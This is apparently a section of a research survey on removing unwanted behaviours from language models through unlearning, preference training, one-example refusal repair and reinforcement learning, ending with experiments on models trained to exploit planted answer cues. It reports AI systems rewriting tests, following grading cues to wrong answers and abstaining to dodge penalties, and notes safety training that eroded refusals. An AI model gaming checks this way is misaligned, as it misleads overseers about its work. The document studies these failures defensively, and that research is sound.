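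In mathematics, the checking program penalizes every wrong answer, so a model can't avoid the penalty by switching from one mistake to another. A monitor that detects only rewritten tests leaves other tricks unpunished. Even when every bad answer is penalized, a model may avoid the penalty by declining to answer. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) examines training that penalizes errors but allows this. In three runs, the model's typical probability of attempting a question it could answer fell below 1 percent within ten steps. When made to answer, it was still right about 95 percent of the time. A larger model also stopped answering, and took more than 6,000 steps to start again.

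## Pushing down stored answers without a limit

Training penalizes fresh mistakes less often as they become rare, but it penalizes stored answers in every pass over the data. Two lines of research show what happens if these repeated penalties continue: unlearning, which tries to remove particular texts or facts from a model, and preference training on fixed pairs of answers.

### How gradient ascent collapses

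TOFU, a common benchmark for unlearning, is a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Ideally, the model ends up as if it had never seen those authors, so the benchmark compares it with a model trained only on the others. The score, called forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A score above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. A model that writes nonsense fails, as does one that still remembers everything.

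In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat. When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update, after about five passes over their 40 questions, and then fell steeply. When it had to forget 5 or 10 percent of the authors, forget quality never reached 0.05. Performance on other material also collapsed. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

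The collapse is fast because the push on a stored answer grows as the answer becomes rarer, as in the earlier arithmetic. In a real model, the push also changes weights that other answers depend on, even when making the stored answer rarer gains nothing. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can satisfy the objective either by lowering the score of the target token or by raising the scores of other tokens. Gradient ascent doesn't specify which tokens should replace the target.

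*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after gradient ascent on data about 10 percent of the authors, Llama 3.2 1B answered a question about the jobs of a man's parents by repeating the word "always". The usual measures, including the probability of the original answer and the word overlap with it, were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting.

### A penalty that fades

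Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is DPO without the good answer. It multiplies the gradient ascent update by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely:

weight = 2p^b ÷ (p^b + p_ref^b)

Here p is the text's probability under the current model, p_ref is its probability under the original model, and b is a setting. The weight starts at 1 because the two probabilities are equal at first. The table uses b = 0.1 and assumes that an update at full weight lowers the text's log-probability by 1.

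| Fall in log-probability | NPO weight | Updates needed by gradient ascent | Updates needed by NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

Gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a simple classifier, in which gradient ascent moves the parameters in proportion to the number of updates and NPO in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam could undo some of the fading, since it cancels any factor that all gradients share. But these runs had at most about 125 updates, too few for the early, larger gradients to drop out of Adam's averages.

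The log-probability covers the whole answer, so a fall of 50 in an answer of 100 tokens leaves each token with about 61 percent of its original probability on average. NPO can therefore almost stop pushing the answer down while the tokens are still fairly likely. A smaller b delays this. At b = 0.01, the weight after a fall of 50 is still 0.76, and as b approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

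On TOFU, only NPO and its variants reached a forget quality above 0.05 when the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors. At 10 percent, the only method to do so while keeping most of the model's ability was NPO combined with a retain term, which is ordinary training on the authors the model should remember. Reweighting the two terms made the same method work even for 90 percent. The model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, much like those of a model that had never been trained on those authors.

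The retain term also improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell as the weight increased to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while the penalty removes the facts. As in the mathematics experiments, penalties worked better alongside some training on good answers.

### What a bounded penalty leaves behind

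A penalty that fades can stop too early. Li and colleagues asked a model trained with NPO what language an invented author writes in. Training had lowered the probability of the original answer, "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the same fact in different words, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) presents this as a general problem, because some of the nearest alternatives to a suppressed answer mean the same thing. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar process for single tokens in Llama 2. NPO turned the second most likely token into the most likely one. Gradient ascent pushed down the other likely tokens as well, until the probability was spread over random ones.

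Li and colleagues propose penalizing the answers the model would give instead. One version spreads the penalty over the most likely tokens at each position. Another samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the stored ones, so part of the training is on-policy again. They report more thorough forgetting on three benchmarks.

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (July 2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues measured where bounded penalties stop. They compared the log-probability of the correct token with that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. This difference, called the margin, is positive if the correct token is still the most likely one. They tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3 and compared each result with a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. In 41 of the 42 cases the margin stayed above that model's,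 and in the remaining case the model that had undergone unlearning had lost its general ability.

Losses like NPO push less against the answer to be forgotten as it becomes unlikely, while training on the material to keep raises the probability of tokens that appear in both sets. Eventually the two effects balance. According to Yin and colleagues' analysis, further passes with the same loss don't shift this balance, so repeating a bounded penalty is no substitute for a stronger one. Gradient ascent gets past that point, but in their tests it destroyed the model's usefulness within tens of updates.

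The remaining margin also matters in practice, since fine-tuning on only 20 forgotten examples brought back much of the rest. To push further without a collapse, Yin and colleagues add a penalty that depends on how far the margin is above that of the model never trained on the authors. The penalty stays strong until the margin reaches that level, then fades. After the same retraining, word overlap with the forgotten answers averaged 0.18 instead of 0.41, but the model performed somewhat worse on the material it should keep. A developer correcting a bad habit rarely has a version of the model that never acquired it, though a variant that uses the model from before unlearning as its reference gave comparable results.

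### The squeezing effect

A penalty on an answer that is already unlikely can change the probabilities of all the others. Suppose a model solves a programming problem by its most common method with probability 0.6 and by a slower method with probability 0.3. It gives up with probability 0.099 and rewrites the tests with probability 0.001. Training then pushes down a stored copy of the rewritten tests with a total step of 5, using the same rule as in the earlier arithmetic.

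| Answer | Before | After one step of 5 | After ten steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite method | 0.600 | 0.889 | 0.976 |
| Slower method | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Gives up | 0.099 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Rewrites the tests | 0.001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

The bad answer starts with a probability of only 0.001, yet the single large step raises the favorite's probability by 0.29. Nearly all of that gain comes from the other two answers. As before, the favorite's logit rises fastest. Ten small steps raise its probability even more, because each increase makes the next one larger. In on-policy training, the average step would be a thousandth the size of the large one, and the probabilities would hardly move.

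In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect. They show that, for a single choice, penalizing an answer always makes that answer less likely and the most likely alternative more likely. The other answers usually lose probability, and they lose more when the model already strongly favors one answer or when the penalized answer is already rare. DPO on stored answers often meets both conditions.

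They tested the effect by training small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers from a standard preference dataset. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of related texts, including rephrased versions of the good and bad answers. All of these became less likely, although the gap between the good and bad answers widened as intended.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the good answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. By comparison, plain imitation had raised the log-probability of the good answers from about −130 to −90. So the model had become much more confident in the tokens it already ranked highest. This can make its text repetitive, and it would strengthen a bad habit if that habit was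 already the most likely behavior.

Their remedy is to train the model to imitate both the good and the bad answer before using DPO, so that the bad answer is no longer rare when the penalties begin. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the ordinary procedure, winning 47 percent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. After six passes, it won 67 and 54 percent. The approach is reasonable when the rejected answer is merely less helpful, but to remove reward hacking this way, a developer would first have to teach the model to hack.

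Later work confirms the mechanism, mostly in small models of a single choice. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the effect and reproduces it with three possible answers, only one of which gained probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) repeats five of Ren and Sutherland's cases and weakens the penalty once the bad answer's probability falls below a threshold. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also read images, reports that DPO's built-in weakening of the penalty is often not enough for bad answers the model already rejects easily.

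The effect is less of a threat when the mistakes are on-policy, meaning the current model generated them. Zhu and colleagues found no irreversible loss of variety from penalties in reinforcement learning. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalties cause such a loss there too, but its own formula includes the factor that makes on-policy penalties fade.

### When the good answer becomes less likely too

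Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that a good answer can lose probability even when it was already the model's favorite, which squeezing alone does not explain. They study likelihood displacement, in which preference training widens the gap between two answers but makes the good one less likely. In their simplest test, a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of imitation training, they trained it with DPO for 100 updates on a single statement.

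Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" at one stage cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. Early in training, "Yes" was among the words that gained most in every stable run, rising by 0.40 on average. This reversal was temporary, and by the 25th update the gains had gone mainly to other spellings of "no". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but mostly in favor of harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

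This happens because of how a model scores words. It represents each word as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by its internal state to get the word's logit. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first of which stands for disagreement, and that "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between their lists, (0, 2). The first number in that difference is 0 because both words express the same amount of disagreement.

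A move of (0, 1) raises the logit of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities start at 0.80 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.15 for "Yes", they become 0.66, 0.006 and 0.34. This is progress by DPO's measure, because "No" is now over 100 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and displacement as one effect. They differ in this example, because "No" was already the most likely answer and squeezing alone would have raised its probability, which instead fell.

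Razin and colleagues then looked for the same problem in safety training. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. One pass of DPO over about 370 pairs, or roughly a dozen updates, reduced the refusal rate on these requests from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. Refusal rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

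In one case, Llama had refused twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Training penalized one refusal for being slightly worse than the other, but refusing itself became less likely, and the trained model wrote the email. The answers came from the same model shortly before training, so fresh examples alone don't prevent the problem. The researchers used the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable, though, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

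To identify risky pairs, they add up the internal states the model passes through while processing each answer, and calculate

similarity score = (good answer's sum · bad answer's sum) − (length of good answer's sum)²

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers as more alike. When they divided general preference data into five groups by this score, the groups with higher scores always showed a greater loss of probability for the good answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

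The proposed filter keeps only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. The table compares it with adding an imitation term for the good answer and with using human-labeled pairs that each contain one refusal and one harmful answer.

| Training | Change in log-probability of good answers, Gemma | Change in log-probability of good answers, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
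| All pairs | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with imitation | +20 | +29 | Did not fall |
| Human-labeled pairs | +55 | +25 | Did not fall |
| Filtered pairs | −46 | −28 | Rose more than with imitation |

The filter protected refusals but didn't stop the displacement. Good answers still became less likely, but the probability presumably went to other refusals instead of harmful answers. The filtered set has only about 18 pairs, so it also allows far less training, which could explain why less went wrong but not why refusals increased. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals declined again when more were kept.

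These results suggest that the two answers in a pair should differ in the behavior the developer wants to change. Training on a pair of honest programs, one slightly tidier than the other, could weaken honest programming in general. Di and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since their models improved most when the rejected solution closely resembled a correct one. The two findings may be compatible, because a rejected solution can look convincing to a reader and still differ considerably from the correct one in the model's internal states. Nobody has measured that difference for their pairs.

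Researchers are still working on displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO driving the probabilities of both answers toward zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) proposes another use for pairs whose answers are too similar to train on directly. Its method tries small changes to the model and favors those that make the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

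### Making negative updates more selective

A drop in the probability of one text shows little about what changed inside the model. In a research post, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) give the example of a model that becomes less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model may have lost the fact, or it may no longer handle the word "capital" properly. When they tested this, unlearning the sentence also weakened "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75 percent as much. The effect barely reached languages with other alphabets, which suggests that much of the damage was to the English wording.

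Sondej and colleagues argue that such broad updates disable an ability without removing it. If a model can no longer answer dangerous questions about biology because its general biological concepts are damaged, training on harmless biology may repair the concepts and bring the answers back. Most methods do this damage and then try to repair it with a retain term. Sondej and colleagues instead try to prevent it with a rule called Disruption Masking. For each weight, the training code compares the change that would make the unwanted text less likely with the change that would improve predictions on text the model should keep. It applies the first change only if both would move the weight in the same direction.

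For example, suppose unlearning would raise weights A and B, while training on the text to keep would raise A and lower B. The rule lets A rise and leaves B unchanged. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines this rule with repeatedly retraining a copy of the model on the unwanted material. The retraining brings back hidden abilities so that unlearning can keep suppressing them. The paper reports a 40 percent improvement over TAR, the best earlier method tested.

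A commenter on the post objected that in one comparison the model had lost too much general ability to be useful, while its accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge had fallen surprisingly little. Sondej replied that slower training would reduce the damage, and agreed that the small fall in accuracy was disappointing. A later method lowered accuracy from 40 to 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, with very little damage to the model's performance on other text. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, by Sondej and Yang, describes an approach of this kind, which removes patterns common to many texts from the model's internal activity before calculating the update.

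The commenter mainly objected that a developer who can recognize bad behavior can simply penalize it in reinforcement learning. If the developer can recognize it only in easy cases, the model may learn to behave well only in those cases, and the commenter doubted that selective unlearning would prevent this better than a heavy penalty. Sondej conceded that the model would probably learn this distinction, at least if ordinary training rewarded the unrecognized bad behavior at the same time. But gradient ascent resembles a negative reward, so a method that makes either more selective might also improve the other. The resemblance is closest for a single update, before the text becomes rare in the model's output.

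So far, the evidence for selective updates comes mainly from tests on facts. Sondej and colleagues expect tendencies such as deceptiveness to be harder to separate from general ability. In an early test on a tendency to make threats, the selective method did less damage to ordinary text than the baseline. The threats still came back when the model was trained on them again, perhaps a little more slowly.

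## What training on a single example can change

The best-known results from training on one example come from thousands of small updates, not from a one-off correction. The closest tests of a single large update average over thousands of examples.

### One math problem, 16,000 updates

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Each training step used a batch of 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. A correct final answer received a reward of 1 and an incorrect one received 0. The GRPO algorithm then updated the model eight times at a learning rate of 0.000001. A full run of 2,000 steps comes to 16,000 updates and over two million answers.

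After training on a single example, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, compared with 35.9 percent after training on 1,209 problems. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its scores on these tests, which inflates both results.

Many different problems worked as the single training example. Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised the model's MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never earned a reward on these two because the answer key was wrong or the problem was too hard.

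One of the best problems to train on is to find the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. Before training, the model could already solve every step up to the final cube root, and 58 percent of its answers were the correct 12.7, although the answer key lists 12.8. Wang and colleagues tried other answer keys, and also removed the reward, leaving only the term in the training formula that encourages varied output.

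| Training on the wind problem | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Variety term only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Key the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| Wrong key the model can learn to give (4) | 57.0% |
| Correct key (12.7) | 73.4% |
| Original key (12.8) | 74.8% |

When the answer key is one the model never guesses, every answer is marked wrong and every advantage is zero, so the result is about the same as with no reward. When the key is 4, training rewards a wrong answer and penalizes right ones, and the result is several points lower than with no reward.

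The run also contains something close to a rare, heavy penalty. Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. For the wind problem, its average score on six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Wang and colleagues suggest that the variety term causes occasional mistakes, which group normalization then penalizes heavily, with an advantage of −2.65 for a single wrong answer among eight. At 99.5 percent accuracy, about five of the 1,024 answers in a step are wrong, so the model receives about 5,000 penalties over a thousand steps. Without the variety term, test scores improved little after step 150. But nobody has run this late phase with lighter penalties, so the size of each penalty may not matter.

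Very long training damaged the model's answers to the wind problem. After about 1,400 steps, these answers mixed correct working with meaningless text in several languages, but the model's answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

### Whether the model learned anything new

Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers properly. Before training, about 40 percent of its answers to MATH500 ended in repetition, and many never reached a result. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding any answer from which the grading program could read a final result, right or wrong. This alone raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for rewarding only correct answers. It accounts for about 80 percent of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the gain across the six tests.

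A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved almost as much from having the wind problem in its prompt as from training on it. Including the problem with a worked solution raised the model's MATH500 accuracy from 51.0 to 75.4 percent, while training on the problem instead raised it to 79.2 percent. Evidently the model already had most of the ability that the example brought out.

Some of that ability may come from having memorized the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only part of each MATH500 question. The model's accuracy fell from 72.2 to 41.2 percent as the visible part got shorter, which is still high for incomplete questions. Gains on this test are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on average from training on the wind problem, and nearly all its runs began to get worse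 within 200 steps.

Wu and colleagues repeated the one-example experiment with logic puzzles. They had to choose puzzles that the model sometimes solved, because it never solved the one their selection method had picked. Within a few dozen steps, the model reached high accuracy even on a puzzle it had solved in only one of 16 attempts before training. Training improved performance on other puzzles of the same type, but not on puzzles of different types.

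*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on a single mathematics problem can improve its answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects works better than ordinary ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that play almost no part in reasoning early in reinforcement learning but contribute to it by the end. Reinforcement learning may therefore build new abilities as well as strengthen old ones, though that study used more than one example.

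The mathematics results show how far the effects of many small updates on one prompt can spread. They don't show that training on one bad answer is enough to remove a bad habit, because the model kept producing new answers, both right and wrong, and rewards for the right ones guided it throughout.

### Restoring refusals with one example

Far fewer updates can restore a model's refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first damaged several models by fine-tuning each on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then trained each model to imitate one short refusal to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" They made ten passes over this single example, for a total of ten updates, at a learning rate of 0.00002.

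The table shows how many of 330 new harmful requests the models complied with. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so GPT-4.1 was trained on ten.

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

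The repair worked equally well after training on 1,000 harmful examples. It barely lowered scores on the ability tests. For example, a Llama model that had also learned to solve school mathematics problems scored 84.7 percent on them both before and after the repair. Using more refusals made the models only slightly safer but reduced their performance on the task they had been trained for.

After the repair, the three open models all complied less often than they had before the damage, which could mean they now refuse too much. The ability tests cover database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive refusals would be most likely.

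Zhang and colleagues used an optimization procedure to choose the refusal from 256 candidates, and the choice affected the result. On Llama-2-7B, general refusals reduced compliance from 95.2 percent to between 0 and 0.3 percent, while a refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4 percent. The researchers explain that general refusals work because training on one changes the model in much the same way as training on the whole set would. The main directions of the update from one general refusal overlap by 75 to 94 percent with those of the average update from all 256.

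The models were also already able to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in two models by training them on ordinary, harmless data. A Llama model that had refused every harmful request complied with 59.6 percent of them after five passes over 100 such examples, or 25 updates. When the researchers made its answers start with "I'm sorry", compliance fell to 2.1 percent with no further training, which shows that the model had kept what it needed to refuse but no longer used it.

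Ten refusals were then enough to bring compliance back to zero. After harmless training on 5,000 examples, 50 refusals were enough. These repairs changed most scores on general ability by less than 4 points, but in one case accuracy on a reading test fell by 10.6 points. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which used larger datasets, found that safety training meant to repair a model sometimes made it less safe, particularly if DPO had caused the original damage.

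These studies train models on the desired answer, so they are evidence about imitation, not penalties. Training on one example may also not work for a model that rewrites its tests, because honest programs for different problems may have almost no code in common, while refusals of very different requests look much alike. One honest program might still restore a habit the model had before it learned to cheat, but it probably could not teach the model a new one.

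### A single large change to the weights

Training can still change direction at each of ten updates. Zhang and colleagues also tried a correction in one step. They calculated the update from one refusal, kept its 20 strongest directions in each weight matrix, multiplied the result by a coefficient that they varied, and added it to the damaged model's weights.

With small coefficients, the model still complied with many harmful requests. Above 0.8, compliance dropped sharply to nearly zero. Above 1.2, the model also began to refuse harmless requests, and its performance on ordinary tasks fell quickly. The best range, 1.0 to 1.2, is narrow, and a developer can find it only by testing several coefficients. A large single correction can therefore work, but doubling it would have ruined this model for ordinary use. Ten ordinary updates are less likely to overcorrect in one respect, because each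 update pushes the model less strongly toward the supplied refusal as it learns to give it.

Model editing also changes a model in one step, but it uses a calculated change to the weights that is meant to replace one stored fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and leave everything else alone. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) tested ROME, a well-known method that edits a single layer. In each of the three language models tested, some single edits destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Most of these edits concerned subjects named by one common word at the start of the prompt.

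The cause was partly a programming flaw. ROME finds a fact by its "key", the internal activity that the subject produces. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the official code mixed two versions of this key in one calculation. The first token of a text also produces unusual internal activity, which explains why subjects at the start of a prompt caused problems. A simple correction prevented the collapse. A single edit is therefore not dangerous in itself, but a miscalculated one can do enormous damage because nothing checks its size before it takes effect. Many edits in a row can also add up to a collapse, which this correction was not designed to prevent.

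ROME inserts a new fact, so nothing in it corresponds directly to a penalty. Its failures are still relevant to very large penalties, because an edit and a penalty can both move weights far outside the range where the calculation behind the update is accurate. Ordinary training has safeguards against this, such as gradient clipping and Adam's limit on step size, but a direct edit bypasses them.

### Few large updates against many small ones

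No experiment seems to have compared one large penalty with many small ones on a language model at the same total learning rate. The nearest comparison uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) tried to make it forget what certain celebrities look like in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*. They calculate one update from 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of a person and apply it to a single layer. They choose the layer based on how strongly it affects the model's recognition of that person and how little the update conflicts with other material.

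They compared this with ten rounds of gradient ascent at two learning rates. A variant of their method applied the single update to all layers. The table gives the percentage of images that the model identified correctly.

| Method | Person to be forgotten | Everyday objects | Celebrities in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 73.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Ten updates, higher learning rate | 0.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
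| Ten updates, lower learning rate | 0.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| One update, all layers | 0.0 | 59.7 | 53.7 |
| One update, selected layer | 0.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that repeated updates have no advantage over a single one. The table supports that, but it doesn't show an advantage for the single update either. When both methods could change every layer, one update and ten gentle ones gave almost the same result. The better score in the last row came from choosing the right layer. Updating a randomly chosen layer gave a much worse result, and the model identified only 33.4 percent of everyday objects correctly.

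The comparison also favored the single update, which used the best of ten step sizes for each person, chosen on a sample of the test images. Gradient ascent had only two fixed learning rates. The comparison did not match the total amount of change the two methods made. With a poorly chosen step size, the single update might have done as much damage as the ten updates at the higher learning rate.

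Theory gives one case in which the right size is known exactly. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies small networks whose weights, after training, are approximately a sum with one term for each training example. One step of gradient ascent on an example moves the weights along that example's own term, so a step of the right size removes it:

step size = weight of the example in the sum ÷ steepness of the loss on that example

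The loss is nearly flat on an example that the network has learned well, so changing the network's response to it takes a large step, as it did for the very strong habit in the earlier arithmetic. In a language model, a bad habit rarely comes from one identifiable example, and nobody can determine its contribution by inspecting the weights. A developer would have to find the right step size by trial and error.

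Ordinary training gives some support to frequent small updates. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that small batches, which produce many updates from the same data, trained stably. For the same amount of computation, they did at least as well as large batches and were less sensitive to settings. The paper advises against combining several batches into one update unless training on several devices. But each of those updates used new text and made good predictions more likely, unlike repeated penalties on one stored answer.

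The length of an experiment can also bias its result. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a paper on a family of Romanian language models, compared learning rates for fine-tuning in runs of 1,000 updates, and the highest rate did best. The paper warns that the highest rate may have won partly because its larger steps made up for the small number of updates, so the result might not hold in a longer run. A short trial of penalties could favor a large penalty for the same reason.

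## Which ways of removing a behavior survive further training

Short trials can also mislead because they end before anyone trains the model again. He and colleagues gave models a bad behavior, removed it by several methods and then trained the corrected models further. They tested a habit with a known trigger, which a developer can target directly, and one that can appear in any conversation.

### A model that cheats on cue

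The first model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Its training set contained 2,000 questions, 80 percent of which included a cue pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. The cue could be supposed grading code, a metadata field, a system note or a claim that an expert had confirmed the answer. In the training answers, a mention of the cue and a stated intention to follow it interrupt the reasoning, which then continues as if they weren't there.

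The model answers each of 200 new questions twice, once with a cue and once without. The exploit rate, which measures cheating, is the share of the questions it answers correctly without the cue for which it switches to the planted option when the cue is present. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was already somewhat inclined to follow such cues, with an exploit rate of 26.1 percent before training and 70.3 percent after.

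### The methods

SFT trains the model on honest solutions to 1,000 other questions that contain cues. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of 500 cheating answers, while ordinary training on questions without cues preserves the model's other abilities. GRPO samples four answers to each question and gives +1 for the right option, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else.

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), introduced by He and colleagues, gives the model practice with bad answers even after it has mostly stopped producing them. During training, the model answers each question from the beginning, as in GRPO, but it also continues cheating answers collected in advance, each cut off at a random point in the first 256 tokens. Only the tokens the current model adds affect the update.

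For example, a stored answer might stop just after the model decides to follow the cue. The model then writes four continuations. Three give the planted option, and one goes back to the problem and solves it. The first three each get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73, so the model learns to abandon a bad answer it has already begun.

Prefix-SFT uses the same interrupted answers but not reinforcement learning. It adds a fixed sentence that rejects the earlier approach, then an honest solution, and trains the model to imitate the added text.

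He and colleagues describe the methods as matched in prompts and updates, but their listed settings match only roughly. SFT made about 94 updates, while GRPO made 60 at two and a half times SFT's learning rate. Gradient ascent used a quarter of SFT's learning rate. Some differences between methods may therefore reflect how far each one moved the weights.

### Results right after the correction

The table gives averages over three runs of each method. GRPO and PEARL started directly from the cheating model, except in the row marked "after SFT", where GRPO followed one pass of SFT.

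| Model | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy with cue | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate | Qwen3-4B, accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
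| GRPO after SFT | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, every method except gradient ascent reduced cheating to well below the original model's rate. The model's reasoning changed too. In a small check on 30 questions, a third of the cheating model's correct answers came after reasoning that had favored the planted option. After each correction, that share was at most 7 percent.

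GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B when it wasn't preceded by SFT. The model kept cheating, and its accuracy on questions without cues fell from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. He et al. attribute the failure to a lack of variation among the sampled answers. A group of four answers provides no signal if all of them cheat. Before the correction, the model answered only 9.7 percent of the questions with cues correctly, so at least two-thirds of the groups would contain no right answer.

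That would explain why the cheating continued, but not why accuracy fell. The score of −0.2 for other wrong answers may have contributed to the fall. If three answers cheat and the fourth picks some other wrong option, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, so training encourages it as strongly as it would a right answer. PEARL, which drops such answers from the update, didn't collapse. Its interrupted answers may also have helped, since some probably stop before the cue comes up and contain only sound reasoning.

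One pass of SFT before GRPO prevented the collapse by giving the model enough honest answers for GRPO to compare with the cheats. However, accuracy without cues was 40.8 percent after both stages, compared with 47.4 percent after SFT alone.

### Retraining on the cheating

He and colleagues then trained the corrected models on the original cheating examples. The table shows exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, where GRPO and PEARL again started without SFT.

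| Method | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

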